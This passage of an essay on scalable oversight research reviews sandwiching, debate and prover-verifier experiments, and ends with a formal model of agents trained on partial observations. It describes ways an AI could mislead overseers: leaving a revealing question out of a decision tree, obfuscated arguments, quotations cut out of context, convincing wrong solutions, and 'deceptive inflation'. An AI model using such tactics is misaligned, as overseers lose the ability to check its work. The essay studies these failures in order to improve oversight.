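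Expertise alone doesn't explain that difference, because neither group consisted of experts. People's starting beliefs affected how much the same help benefited them. This effect is hard to see with exam questions, because hardly anyone cares which answer about contract law or cell biology is right. People who oversee a powerful model may care a great deal about the answer. A reviewer whose employer hopes to release a new model next month has a reason to find its safety assessment convincing, and participants with no stake in the answer are poor stand-ins for that reviewer, however little they know.

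### Customers who can't program

When a person commissions something, the model has to find out what they want, whereas it could in principle answer an exam question without any information from the person. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandwiching experiment based on this situation. The user knows little about software and starts with a one-sentence request for a website, such as a platform for sharing recipes. The model has to turn this into a requirements document, which sets out what the finished site must do. Zhou and colleagues scored the document as well as the site, because reviewing code takes expertise and bugs could be mistaken for misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

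Their method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the system asks the user to choose between or rank options, and the user can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system records the preference, revises the rest of the tree to fit, and moves on to the next decision. When none are left, it writes the document.

Zhou and colleagues prepared a target document for each of 37 test cases, based on real websites, and divided it into individual requirements. They scored each new document by the share of those requirements it met. They compared their method with free conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document without asking any questions.

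| Model writing the document | No questions asked | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54 percent, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro's relative gain over free conversation, the weakest result in the table. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19 percent and Claude's by less than 4 percent. Zhou and colleagues also claim that non-experts can produce expert-level documents this way, but the comparison includes no expert steering the same models, so nobody can calculate the gap recovered.

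The bigger difficulty is that a language model played the non-expert in these runs. DeepSeek-R1 was shown the intended requirements and told to behave like a layperson, and another language model did the marking. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user against real people's interactions, but its handicap still differed from a real customer's. It had been given detailed requirements and only had to act as if it couldn't put them into words, whereas real customers often discover what they want by seeing something that isn't right.

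With that caution, one result bears on human non-experts. With two of the three models, free conversation led to a worse document than no conversation, while closed questions about specific choices led to a better one. A layperson who doesn't know what to ask may do better if the system asks the questions. But the system then also decides which questions come up, and the layperson can't oversee a choice it never mentions. That may be harmless if the model is trying to help, but a model that is trying to hide something could leave the question that would reveal it out of the tree.

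### Knowledge that somebody already has

The MMLU participants lacked knowledge that other people had already discovered, written up in textbooks and turned into exam questions. The assistant had probably trained on much of that text. In the target case, only the model has the relevant knowledge. This difference matters in several ways, most of which concern the model rather than the overseer.

A language model's training text repeatedly states well-established facts correctly, and people who rate the model's answers can look those facts up. Training therefore pushes the model towards the truth on the same subjects for which experimenters have an answer key. Nothing comparable would push a superhuman model to report truthfully on a matter that no person has written about and no rater can check.

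Existing knowledge also comes with explanations. Generations of teachers have worked out how to explain inflation or osmosis to a beginner, including which comparisons help and which misunderstandings to head off, and an assistant can repeat their explanations. No teacher has ever tried to explain a concept that only a model has. The ban on expert input in sandwiching doesn't keep these explanations out. The overseers can't open a medical textbook, but the model has very likely trained on many, so they still benefit from the experts' work whenever it explains something well.

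There is also a serious argument for using non-experts. A patient who doesn't know that grapefruit juice can interfere with certain medicines won't think to ask about it. Any pharmacist could answer the question, but that helps only if the patient talks to one. As long as the experiment keeps experts out, the layperson is about as lost as someone facing a fact that nobody knows. People in that position have to decide what to ask, when to demand evidence and when to admit that they can't tell, and they may well do this in much the same way whether or not an expert exists somewhere else. If so, an experiment with laypeople can show how overseers handle their own ignorance, even if it can't show how a superhuman model would behave.

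This suggests treating successes and failures differently. Laypeople may succeed because the model repeated well-tested facts in a well-tested explanation, an advantage that disappears in the target case. When they believe a confident falsehood they couldn't check, it's hard to see why the absence of any expert would make them more careful. But not every failure carries over. The target case involves unrestricted people, including the best specialists alive, who know what errors in their field usually look like and which results are too good to be true. Laypeople may fail because they lack that experience, so developers should worry about the failures that specialists would share.

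### Lawyers and their clients

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and early critic of sandwiching, likened it to hiring a lawyer. He made the comparison after Cotra told him that nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard, because so little effort had gone into it. Wentworth thought there was an enormous amount of evidence about very similar problems, and that lawyers were only one source of it.

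He gave two more examples from his own experience. A product designer who can't code works with an engineer who doesn't understand what the designer wants, and the product comes out much worse than if the designer were also a fluent programmer. A mortgage salesman tries to find the best loan for a customer who knows nothing about mortgages, and the customer probably ends up with a worse one than an expert would have chosen. The engineer and the salesman are both honest and competent, and both have every reason to help. He also predicted that the most impressive-looking solutions would avoid the hard part, since it is easier to look good than to solve a hard problem.

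Cotra accepted that the problem might be hard to solve without new ideas, but thought that trying to solve it could produce them. She also sided with those who hoped to make up for the client's missing years of study with many small pieces of work. For instance, someone choosing a place to live could in theory send one copy of themselves to check the safety of one neighbourhood, and others to check other features and neighbourhoods. These copies would pass their findings to more copies, who would compare neighbourhoods and then cities. Each copy would think only briefly, but together they might choose as well as one person who had years to decide. This works only if the problem divides into parts that people can judge separately, and Cotra said the approach might not work out.

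Clients can protect themselves from bad lawyers by getting a second opinion, relying on a professional body to license and discipline lawyers, or suing for malpractice. But the first two depend on other experts, and a lawsuit comes after the damage. Participants in sandwiching aren't allowed to consult experts, and people overseeing superhuman AI would have none to consult, so the fact that clients manage tolerably well is less reassuring than it seems. On the other hand, no client can wipe a lawyer's memory and ask the same question again, let alone do so twenty times for very little money. The MMLU participants did a modest version of this, and it helped them. Centuries of experience with human advisers are therefore strong evidence that goodwill isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what this kind of repeated questioning could achieve.

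Bowman and colleagues' results don't show whether Wentworth or Cotra is right. Non-experts with a helpful adviser did better than they did alone and worse than experts supposedly would, as Wentworth would have expected. But conversation was about the simplest method they could have tried, and Cotra never claimed it would be enough.

Comparing assisted laypeople with assisted experts would test both positions more rigorously. In an appendix, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposes giving both groups the same assistance and seeing whether the models they train behave alike. Ideally, the overseers' own expertise should no longer matter once they have the assistance. If the assisted experts stay well ahead, the method still depends on knowledge that the overseer brings, and people overseeing a superhuman model would not have enough of it. Bowman and colleagues had no assisted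 experts, only published estimates of what experts could do. Their closest case was the participant who was so good at trivia, whose results they had to leave out.

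## Is an overseer short of time a fair stand-in?

Experts can differ from laypeople in values as well as knowledge. A physician may worry more about side effects than a patient does, so when they disagree about a model's medical advice, the patient's lack of knowledge may be only part of the reason. A time limit avoids this problem, because the same person can judge an answer in five minutes and again after spending an afternoon on it, with the same expertise and values.

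Bowman and colleagues limited overseers' time in their five-minute reading task. Using the slow verdict as the reference answer assumes that it is better than the quick one and that the two differ only in the time spent.

### Ninety seconds with a story

Two studies from 2022 tested whether debate helps hurried readers, using the same collection of 5,000-word stories as Bowman and colleagues. In the earlier one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. About half the arguments defended the wrong answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

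The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with each story, enough to read 5 to 10 percent of it at an ordinary pace. They worked under three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and both sides' quotations, or with the story, quotations and arguments. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly; guessing would score 50. Parrish and colleagues had picked each wrong answer because hurried readers often chose it, people who had read the whole story thought it the most tempting wrong answer, or both.

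| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story alone | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Time pressure could explain the difference, because clicking a quotation took the judge straight to that place in the story, while an argument took time to weigh and might be deceptive. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

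The judges may not have been short of time in the way the researchers intended. In a pilot, people did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the main experiment, half of those who saw quotations answered within a minute, and judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate. But the judges were crowdworkers paid per question, so they had a reason to hurry, and nobody can read 5,000 words in two minutes. The results suggest that an extra half-minute helps little, but they don't show whether judges would do better with an extra half-hour.

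Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had professional writers add a counter-argument to each one. They also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed five minutes per judgment. They based this limit on the pilot, so that even fairly slow judges could read the arguments and consult the story. Everyone saw the quotations. Judges could also abstain, and the bonuses made this worthwhile if they were less than 60 percent sure.

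Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time without the opening arguments and 72.8 percent with them. Once the counter-arguments were available too, the figures were 74.8 and 72.2 percent. The share of wrong answers was about 17 percent without arguments and between 20 and 21 percent with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the judges' bonuses so that it paid to abstain when they were less than 75 percent confident, judges gave wrong answers between 13 and 14 percent of the time with or without arguments.

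Poorly written arguments probably don't explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85 percent of the counter-arguments in the sample clearly answered the other side. They partly attributed the result to questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where both answers were defensible. More time might not settle those questions. A second turn of debate may also help less than expected. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

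Short debates can help people who lack something other than time. In Carro and colleagues' study, non-expert judges decided between claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Improvement was easier to show here than in Parrish and colleagues' study, because these judges started with only their prior beliefs, while Parrish and colleagues' judges always had a story to search. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from the reading studies that people can't use short debates at all.

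### Forty-five seconds with a sum

Researchers can also use a time limit to measure how easy a model's work is to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Most adults could solve these problems in a few minutes, so the people checking the solutions were limited mainly by time.

In their training method, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. On some problems the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and on others for wrong solutions that convince it. The researchers then train a new verifier on data that includes the prover's latest misleading solutions, and repeat the process. For comparison, they also train a prover that is rewarded only for getting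 the right final answer.

They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They collected 15,983 judgments, gave no feedback on them, and capped each person's work at four hours to limit learning and fatigue. They excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The checkers became slower and less accurate as the prover trained only for right answers improved, but faster and more accurate with the prover that had to convince a small verifier. By the end of training, the second prover's solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct, though it still solved fewer problems than the first prover. Training it to convince the small verifier had apparently led it to write in a way that suited hurried people too, which the researchers had not expected.

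The 45-second limit makes one part of the result hard to interpret because it penalises solutions both for being long and for being unintelligible. The prover trained only for right answers began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and later they became largely unintelligible. Someone with ten minutes might be able to follow a long solution but still not an unintelligible one.

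The evidence about deception is weaker. People also became worse at judging the deliberately wrong solutions as the prover's training went on, which suggests that the errors were becoming subtler. But this result came from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw solutions from the training rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The prover had also trained only against the small verifier. Training it against the hurried people might have taught it which errors they tend to miss.

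### A judge who checks one number

The best argument for using hurried overseers comes from the original theory of debate. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the judge is a computer program with a limited running time, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge resembles a person with a deadline, because both could work out the answer if they had enough time.

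Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One of their examples, counting prime numbers, also works on a small scale. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, Alice, says seven. Her opponent, Bob, says she is wrong. Alice must now split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob must say which count is false. They repeat this until one number is left.

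| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5 and awards Bob the win. The judge never counted the primes and only had to check that the counts for each pair of halves added up to the total, then test one number at the end. Alice could have lied about a different half, but because her total was wrong, her count for at least one half had to be wrong at every step. If she had told the truth, every count would have been correct, and Bob's objections would have led to a number she was right about.

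Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes 20 rounds. The judge's work barely increases even when finding the answer takes far more work.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem. If the debaters are perfect, a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in many board games. A judge who sees one debater's answer and evidence, with no opponent, can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

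*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent result on how much the judge has to read. It considers a computation made of many simple steps, each combining two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the result of every step, so the transcript is as long as the computation. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's message, the output of that step and its two inputs. This is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation of *s* steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

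If this is how debate helps, an experiment with hurried people is a fair test, as long as the debate narrows to something they can check in the time they have. Parrish and colleagues' debates didn't narrow in this way, so their judges had to weigh paragraphs against each other. The quotations, which did help, were the closest thing to a single checkable step. The results are therefore evidence against short written exchanges more than against the theory.

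The theory's judge also never gets tired or misreads a number. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and say experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough. They suggest debates between people in which the experts have much more time than the judge, more information, or expertise the judge lacks.

### Errors nobody can find

To win, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie. That is easy with 16 numbers, but in a large problem it may take more computation than any real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

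A related problem had already appeared in tests of debate with human debaters and judges, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). They changed the rules whenever they found a trick that worked. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later, depending on what the other side said. They dealt with this by adding cross-examination, which holds debaters to what they meant at the time.

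They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits. Bob runs a standard test that quickly shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice argues that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but neither Bob nor Alice knows which. Bob has to guess, then guess again when that half is split in two, and so on about 1,000 times. If he guesses wrong even once, the debate ends at a number that isn't a divisor, and the judge sides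 with Alice.

Bob could solve the problem in this case by teaching the judge the quick test. But there may be no such test for an argument about whether a new AI model is safe, and Bob's confidence that Alice is wrong may rest on broad experience that he can't turn into a short proof.

Giving the judge more time doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the judge isn't the one who has to find the error. A weakness of experiments with hurried overseers is that choosing tasks on which extra time produces a reliable answer rules out these arguments. For example, anyone who reads a story for half an hour can catch most false claims about it, so an unhurried reader can supply the reference answer. Researchers could include obfuscated arguments by using answers they know some other way. Whoever made a 600-digit number by multiplying two primes, for instance, knows that it isn't prime,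 however long others search for its factors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with a protocol called prover–estimator debate. According to an abstract published by the UK AI Security Institute, they were trying to stop the dishonest debater from using obfuscation, which takes little effort, to force the honest one to solve a much harder problem. Under the new rules, Bob puts a probability on each step instead of having to name the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

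Suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. Bob knows the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the error is, so he gives each step a 99 percent chance of being correct. The whole argument then has about a 37 percent chance of being correct. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she has no good reason to dispute one estimate rather than another.

The protocol's guarantee holds only if very small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. A true argument with 100 steps can fail that condition, because Bob can make it look unlikely too by taking one percentage point off every step. Honest debaters therefore need arguments that survive small doubts, and such arguments may not always exist. One researcher admired the proof but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation threatens methods that break problems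 into parts. The researcher was more excited about work that includes experiments.

### What more hours would fix

Sometimes an AI system's advantage amounts to extra thinking time. A model might search ten million lines of code for places where a password could leak, or compare every pair of results in 2,000 experiments. Each step is ordinary, and a person could do them all given a few centuries. A reviewer with one afternoon is in much the same position as a crowdworker with 90 seconds to look through a long story. If an opposing model can direct hurried judges to the line that matters, it should be able to do the same for the reviewer.

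However, the extra time needed can be absurdly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers reasoning that an AI system can check in a short form, but that people can check only once it is expanded into steps they understand. The expanded version can easily be so long that even the AI system couldn't produce it. Debaters must then work through an argument that nobody has written down, and natural ways of doing so run into obfuscation again. Giving a reader half an hour instead of 90 seconds multiplies their time by 20, so we can learn little from that comparison about cases where people would need a trillion times as long.

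More time may not give a judge a concept they lack, but Irving and colleagues thought the judge could sometimes manage without it. They imagined a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, checking a conclusion about "functors" and "left adjoints". If both debaters agree on the premises, the judge can see whether the conclusion follows without knowing what the terms mean, just as one can tell that if all blickets are red and this is a blicket, then this is red. But they conceded that people constantly use complex concepts in ways they can't formalise. A debater might also need a kind of reasoning that is new to the judge, and be unable to convince the judge that it is sound.

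Haste may create mistakes of its own. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Of the psychological studies they cite, two found that time pressure affected this bias and one did not. If haste makes people more biased, experiments with 45-second or 90-second limits will exaggerate the failures of reviewers who have weeks. If unhurried people are equally biased, they will put the same mistakes into the reference answers, and the experiment will count those mistakes as correct.

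Researchers could find out how much of a handicap comes from lack of time by varying the time limit far more than Parrish and colleagues did. They could give similar people one minute, an hour or a week with the same material, with and without a debate, and mark the results against answers that don't depend on anyone's slow reading. If people without a debate eventually match those answers, they lacked time, and debate should help less as the limit grows. If their accuracy levels off well below that, they lack something else. A debate that still helped them after a week would be much better evidence that debate can help people oversee superhuman AI than one that helped only with a one-minute limit, when it may just have saved them some reading.

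## Is an overseer denied information a fair stand-in?

A reader given 90 seconds with the story might still find the crucial line unaided. Researchers can rule this out by withholding the story, so that the overseer knows only what the debaters reveal about it. The clearest results in favour of debate come from experiments with this handicap.

### Judges who never see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such an experiment at New York University. They used only the science fiction from the collection of stories in the experiments on hurried readers, so that judges could almost never guess the answer from what they already knew. Both debaters had the full story, while the judge had the question and two possible answers. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the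 software highlighted so that the judge knew it was word for word. Even if both debaters quoted as much as they were allowed, a round revealed less than 2 percent of an average story.

Nineteen people took turns at debating and judging: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop. They then gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them by this formula:

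score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The penalty for extra rounds kept judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

Consultants defended an answer picked at random and had twice as much space. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates.

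When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40 percent of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates out of AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These 21 made 953 judgments on 47 questions. A separate test measured how well people could guess when they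 saw only a question and its two answers. The researchers also used AI judges, which had no access to the story.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgments in both studies.

| Who judged whom | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50 | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50 | 80 | 78 | about 92.5 |
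| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

The scores for people with the whole story are estimates. If those estimates are right, debates between people closed about 80 percent of the gap in the first study, and consultancy closed 56 percent. In the second study, debate closed 97 percent of the gap for human judges if careful readers would score 89 percent, but only 70 percent of the gap if they would score 100 percent.

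Accuracy also doesn't show how confident the judges were. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right 88 percent of the time. The scoring formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the average score in these debates was −0.89, only slightly above the −1 a judge would get by rating the answers equally likely and stopping immediately. The other three conditions averaged below −1. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges tended to be underconfident. About two-thirds of their judgments were made with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were correct.

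Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because developers can train a system to be persuasive without knowing the right answers. But it would be a poor reason for confidence if it depended on the text being the only thing the judge lacked.

### The same debates with nothing hidden

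Kenton and colleagues tested this with nine sets of two-choice questions, using 128 questions from each. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models for the judges.

In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see: a story, a Wikipedia article, or a specialist's explanation of the answer to a GPQA science question. In five others, the judge had everything the debaters had. These covered exam subjects, common misconceptions, school maths, formal logic, and GPQA questions without the explanations. The ninth set combined text and images, which the judge and the debaters could all see.

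The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone, without the hidden text.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference wasn't significant. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. So debate clearly helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro when it gave them access to a text, and otherwise helped them a little or not at all. Khan and colleagues had earlier found much the same on a smaller scale, when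 Claude 2 judged debates about exam questions between more capable GPT-4 models and did no better than it did alone.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and it chose the right one on 88 percent of the hidden-text questions. Judges who usually agreed with it therefore did well, and overall accuracy on those questions was higher than when one debater chose its side and faced an opponent. But the judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong choices and a few more of the right ones. Which protocol is better depends on how often the AI system is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

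Every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the text. The judges in these experiments were able to use the missing information and lacked only access to it.

### What a quotation can carry

Khan and colleagues' quotation checker is a simple program that searches the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quotation according to whether it matches, and the researchers told judges to trust only those that do. A debater can write anything around a quotation but can't change the story's text.

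Suppose a judge must decide whether the captain or the cook disabled a spaceship's radio in an invented story. The debater arguing that the captain did it quotes this line: "The captain pulled out the fuse, and the radio went dead." The judge can now answer without knowing what the story's other 5,000 words say, and without any skill that only the debaters have.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. If the story reads "The mate swore that the cook had taken the fuse, but he was lying", a debater could quote only "the cook had taken the fuse", and the checker would approve it. An opponent can expose this by quoting the rest of the sentence, but a judge facing a lone consultant has to suspect that there is more and ask for it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges' failure to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 74 percent of wrong judgments in consultancy.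 The most common problem in debate was that the honest debater chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67 percent of the errors. Better debaters should make this mistake less often.

Now change the question to whether the cook *could* have disabled the radio, and suppose the debaters quote four facts:

- The radio sent a message at nine o'clock.
- The operator found it dead at ten.
- The cook signed a book in the engine room at half past nine.
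- The walk between the engine room and the radio takes forty minutes.

The debater accusing the cook says that the cook had half an hour left after signing the book. Verification guarantees that all four quotations are genuine, but it leaves the inference to the judge. To reject the accusation, the judge has to work out that the cook couldn't have reached the radio by ten, and then that he couldn't have left it after nine and still signed the book at half past nine. Most people can do this, but a fifth quotation wouldn't help a judge who couldn't.

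This happened in the formal logic debates in Kenton and colleagues' study. A typical question gives a few statements, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether some conclusion about Fae follows from them. The researchers read 12 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't make use of it.

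Narrowing the dispute to one step, as in the prime-counting example, might overcome a judge's lack of skill. In the cook's case, the honest debater could ask the judge to confirm only that forty minutes is longer than thirty. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues required their debaters to do this, so their studies didn't test stricter protocols.

Debate could also have helped less for other reasons when nothing was hidden from the judge. A judge with its own opinion on an exam question can ignore the debate, whereas a judge without the story has to rely on it. Debate also had less room to raise the judge's score. GPT-4 alone answered more than 70 percent of the questions correctly in most of Khan and colleagues' early tests, while their AI judges scored 48 percent without the story. Debaters defending a false answer to an exam question sometimes conceded, probably because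 their developers had trained them to be honest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had practised answering questions far more than judging debates.

Information can also be useful without coming from a hidden text. Debate also helped people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where the debaters had no private document but could still tell the judges new facts. The debaters couldn't prove those facts with certified quotations, so the judges had to decide whom to believe.

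Verified quotations may explain a large part of the success with hidden stories. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best when they saw only quotations, less well when they also saw arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. Of the human judges who responded to a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. The hurried readers in the earlier studies also benefited from quotations but not from arguments. AI judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, which Kenton and colleagues take as a hint that rebuttals contributed little.

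The study by Michael and colleagues fits this account less well, because they excluded questions that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context. Their judges had to combine several pieces of evidence. Still, the debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, around 1,000 characters, and fluent English readers already had the skill to interpret that text.

Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing superhuman AI would have anything like the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need different evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also warn that some of what a model learns in training may be impossible to cite or check with any particular tool. Without such evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer can invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge has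 no way to find out.

### Two hundred tokens at a time

The researcher who set out four criteria for sandwiching projects in 2021 applied them to a hidden-information project and foresaw several of these difficulties. In the proposed experiment, a model answers questions about a document almost as long as the model can take in. Each person who provides the model's training signal sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Each question should require information from several parts of the document, so that no single snippet is enough to answer it.

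The author gave the project 5 out of 5 for its aligned metric, since people who read the whole document can mark the answers. Itilscored 3 on whether the model is narrowly superhuman, because the model would surpass people only through a rather artificial restriction and suitable questions would be hard to find. Overseeing an answer would be too easy if one short passage settled the question, but models from 2021 might not be able to answer questions that depended on many passages.

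The score for headroom was only 2. A model that had learned to answer questions about short documents might do nearly as well on long ones without any new oversight method. Using a larger model would also be one of the best ways to improve results, so the project met only the milder version of that criterion.

The plan of attack scored 4. One model would learn to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, a second would search the document for the snippet most likely to convince the first, and a third would choose the answer with the best support. The author thought this could fail if a passage turned out to matter only after several steps of reasoning, or if a snippet was misleading out of context. The cook's fuse is an example of the second problem, and the plan includes no opponent who could quote the rest of the sentence.

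These scores rate the design as a research project. A design that scores badly on headroom can still resemble a situation that real overseers face.

### When the overseer sees only the log

People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, already see only part of what happens. For example, someone may rate ChatGPT's summary of web pages without opening the pages. A programming agent runs commands in the background and reports at the end. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) expect this partial view to become normal for human feedback as tasks get longer. So withholding information from an overseer in an experiment recreates a limitation that real overseers have.

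Lang and colleagues model what happens when developers train an agent on such feedback. Let *s* be everything that happens during a task, step by step, and *G*(*s*) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only the observations *O*(*s*), such as a log, and forms a belief about what might have produced them. *B*(*s*′ | *o*) is the probability they give to the sequence *s*′ after observing *o*. Their estimate of the task's value is the average over everything they think may have happened:

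*G*obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′), summed over all possible *s*′

When the evaluator compares two attempts, they tend to prefer the one with the higher estimate, and do so more reliably when the difference is bigger. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it recovers *G*obs up to a constant, and the agent learns the behaviour with the highest average *G*obs, which may not be the one with the highest average *G*.

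The model allows two kinds of error. Overestimation is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, comparing the trained agent with one that behaves as well as possible:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent causes more overestimation than the ideal agent and also looks better than it.
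- Overjustification: the agent causes less underestimation than the ideal agent but is actually worse.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Training only has to reward behaviour that leaves the evaluator with a false impression.

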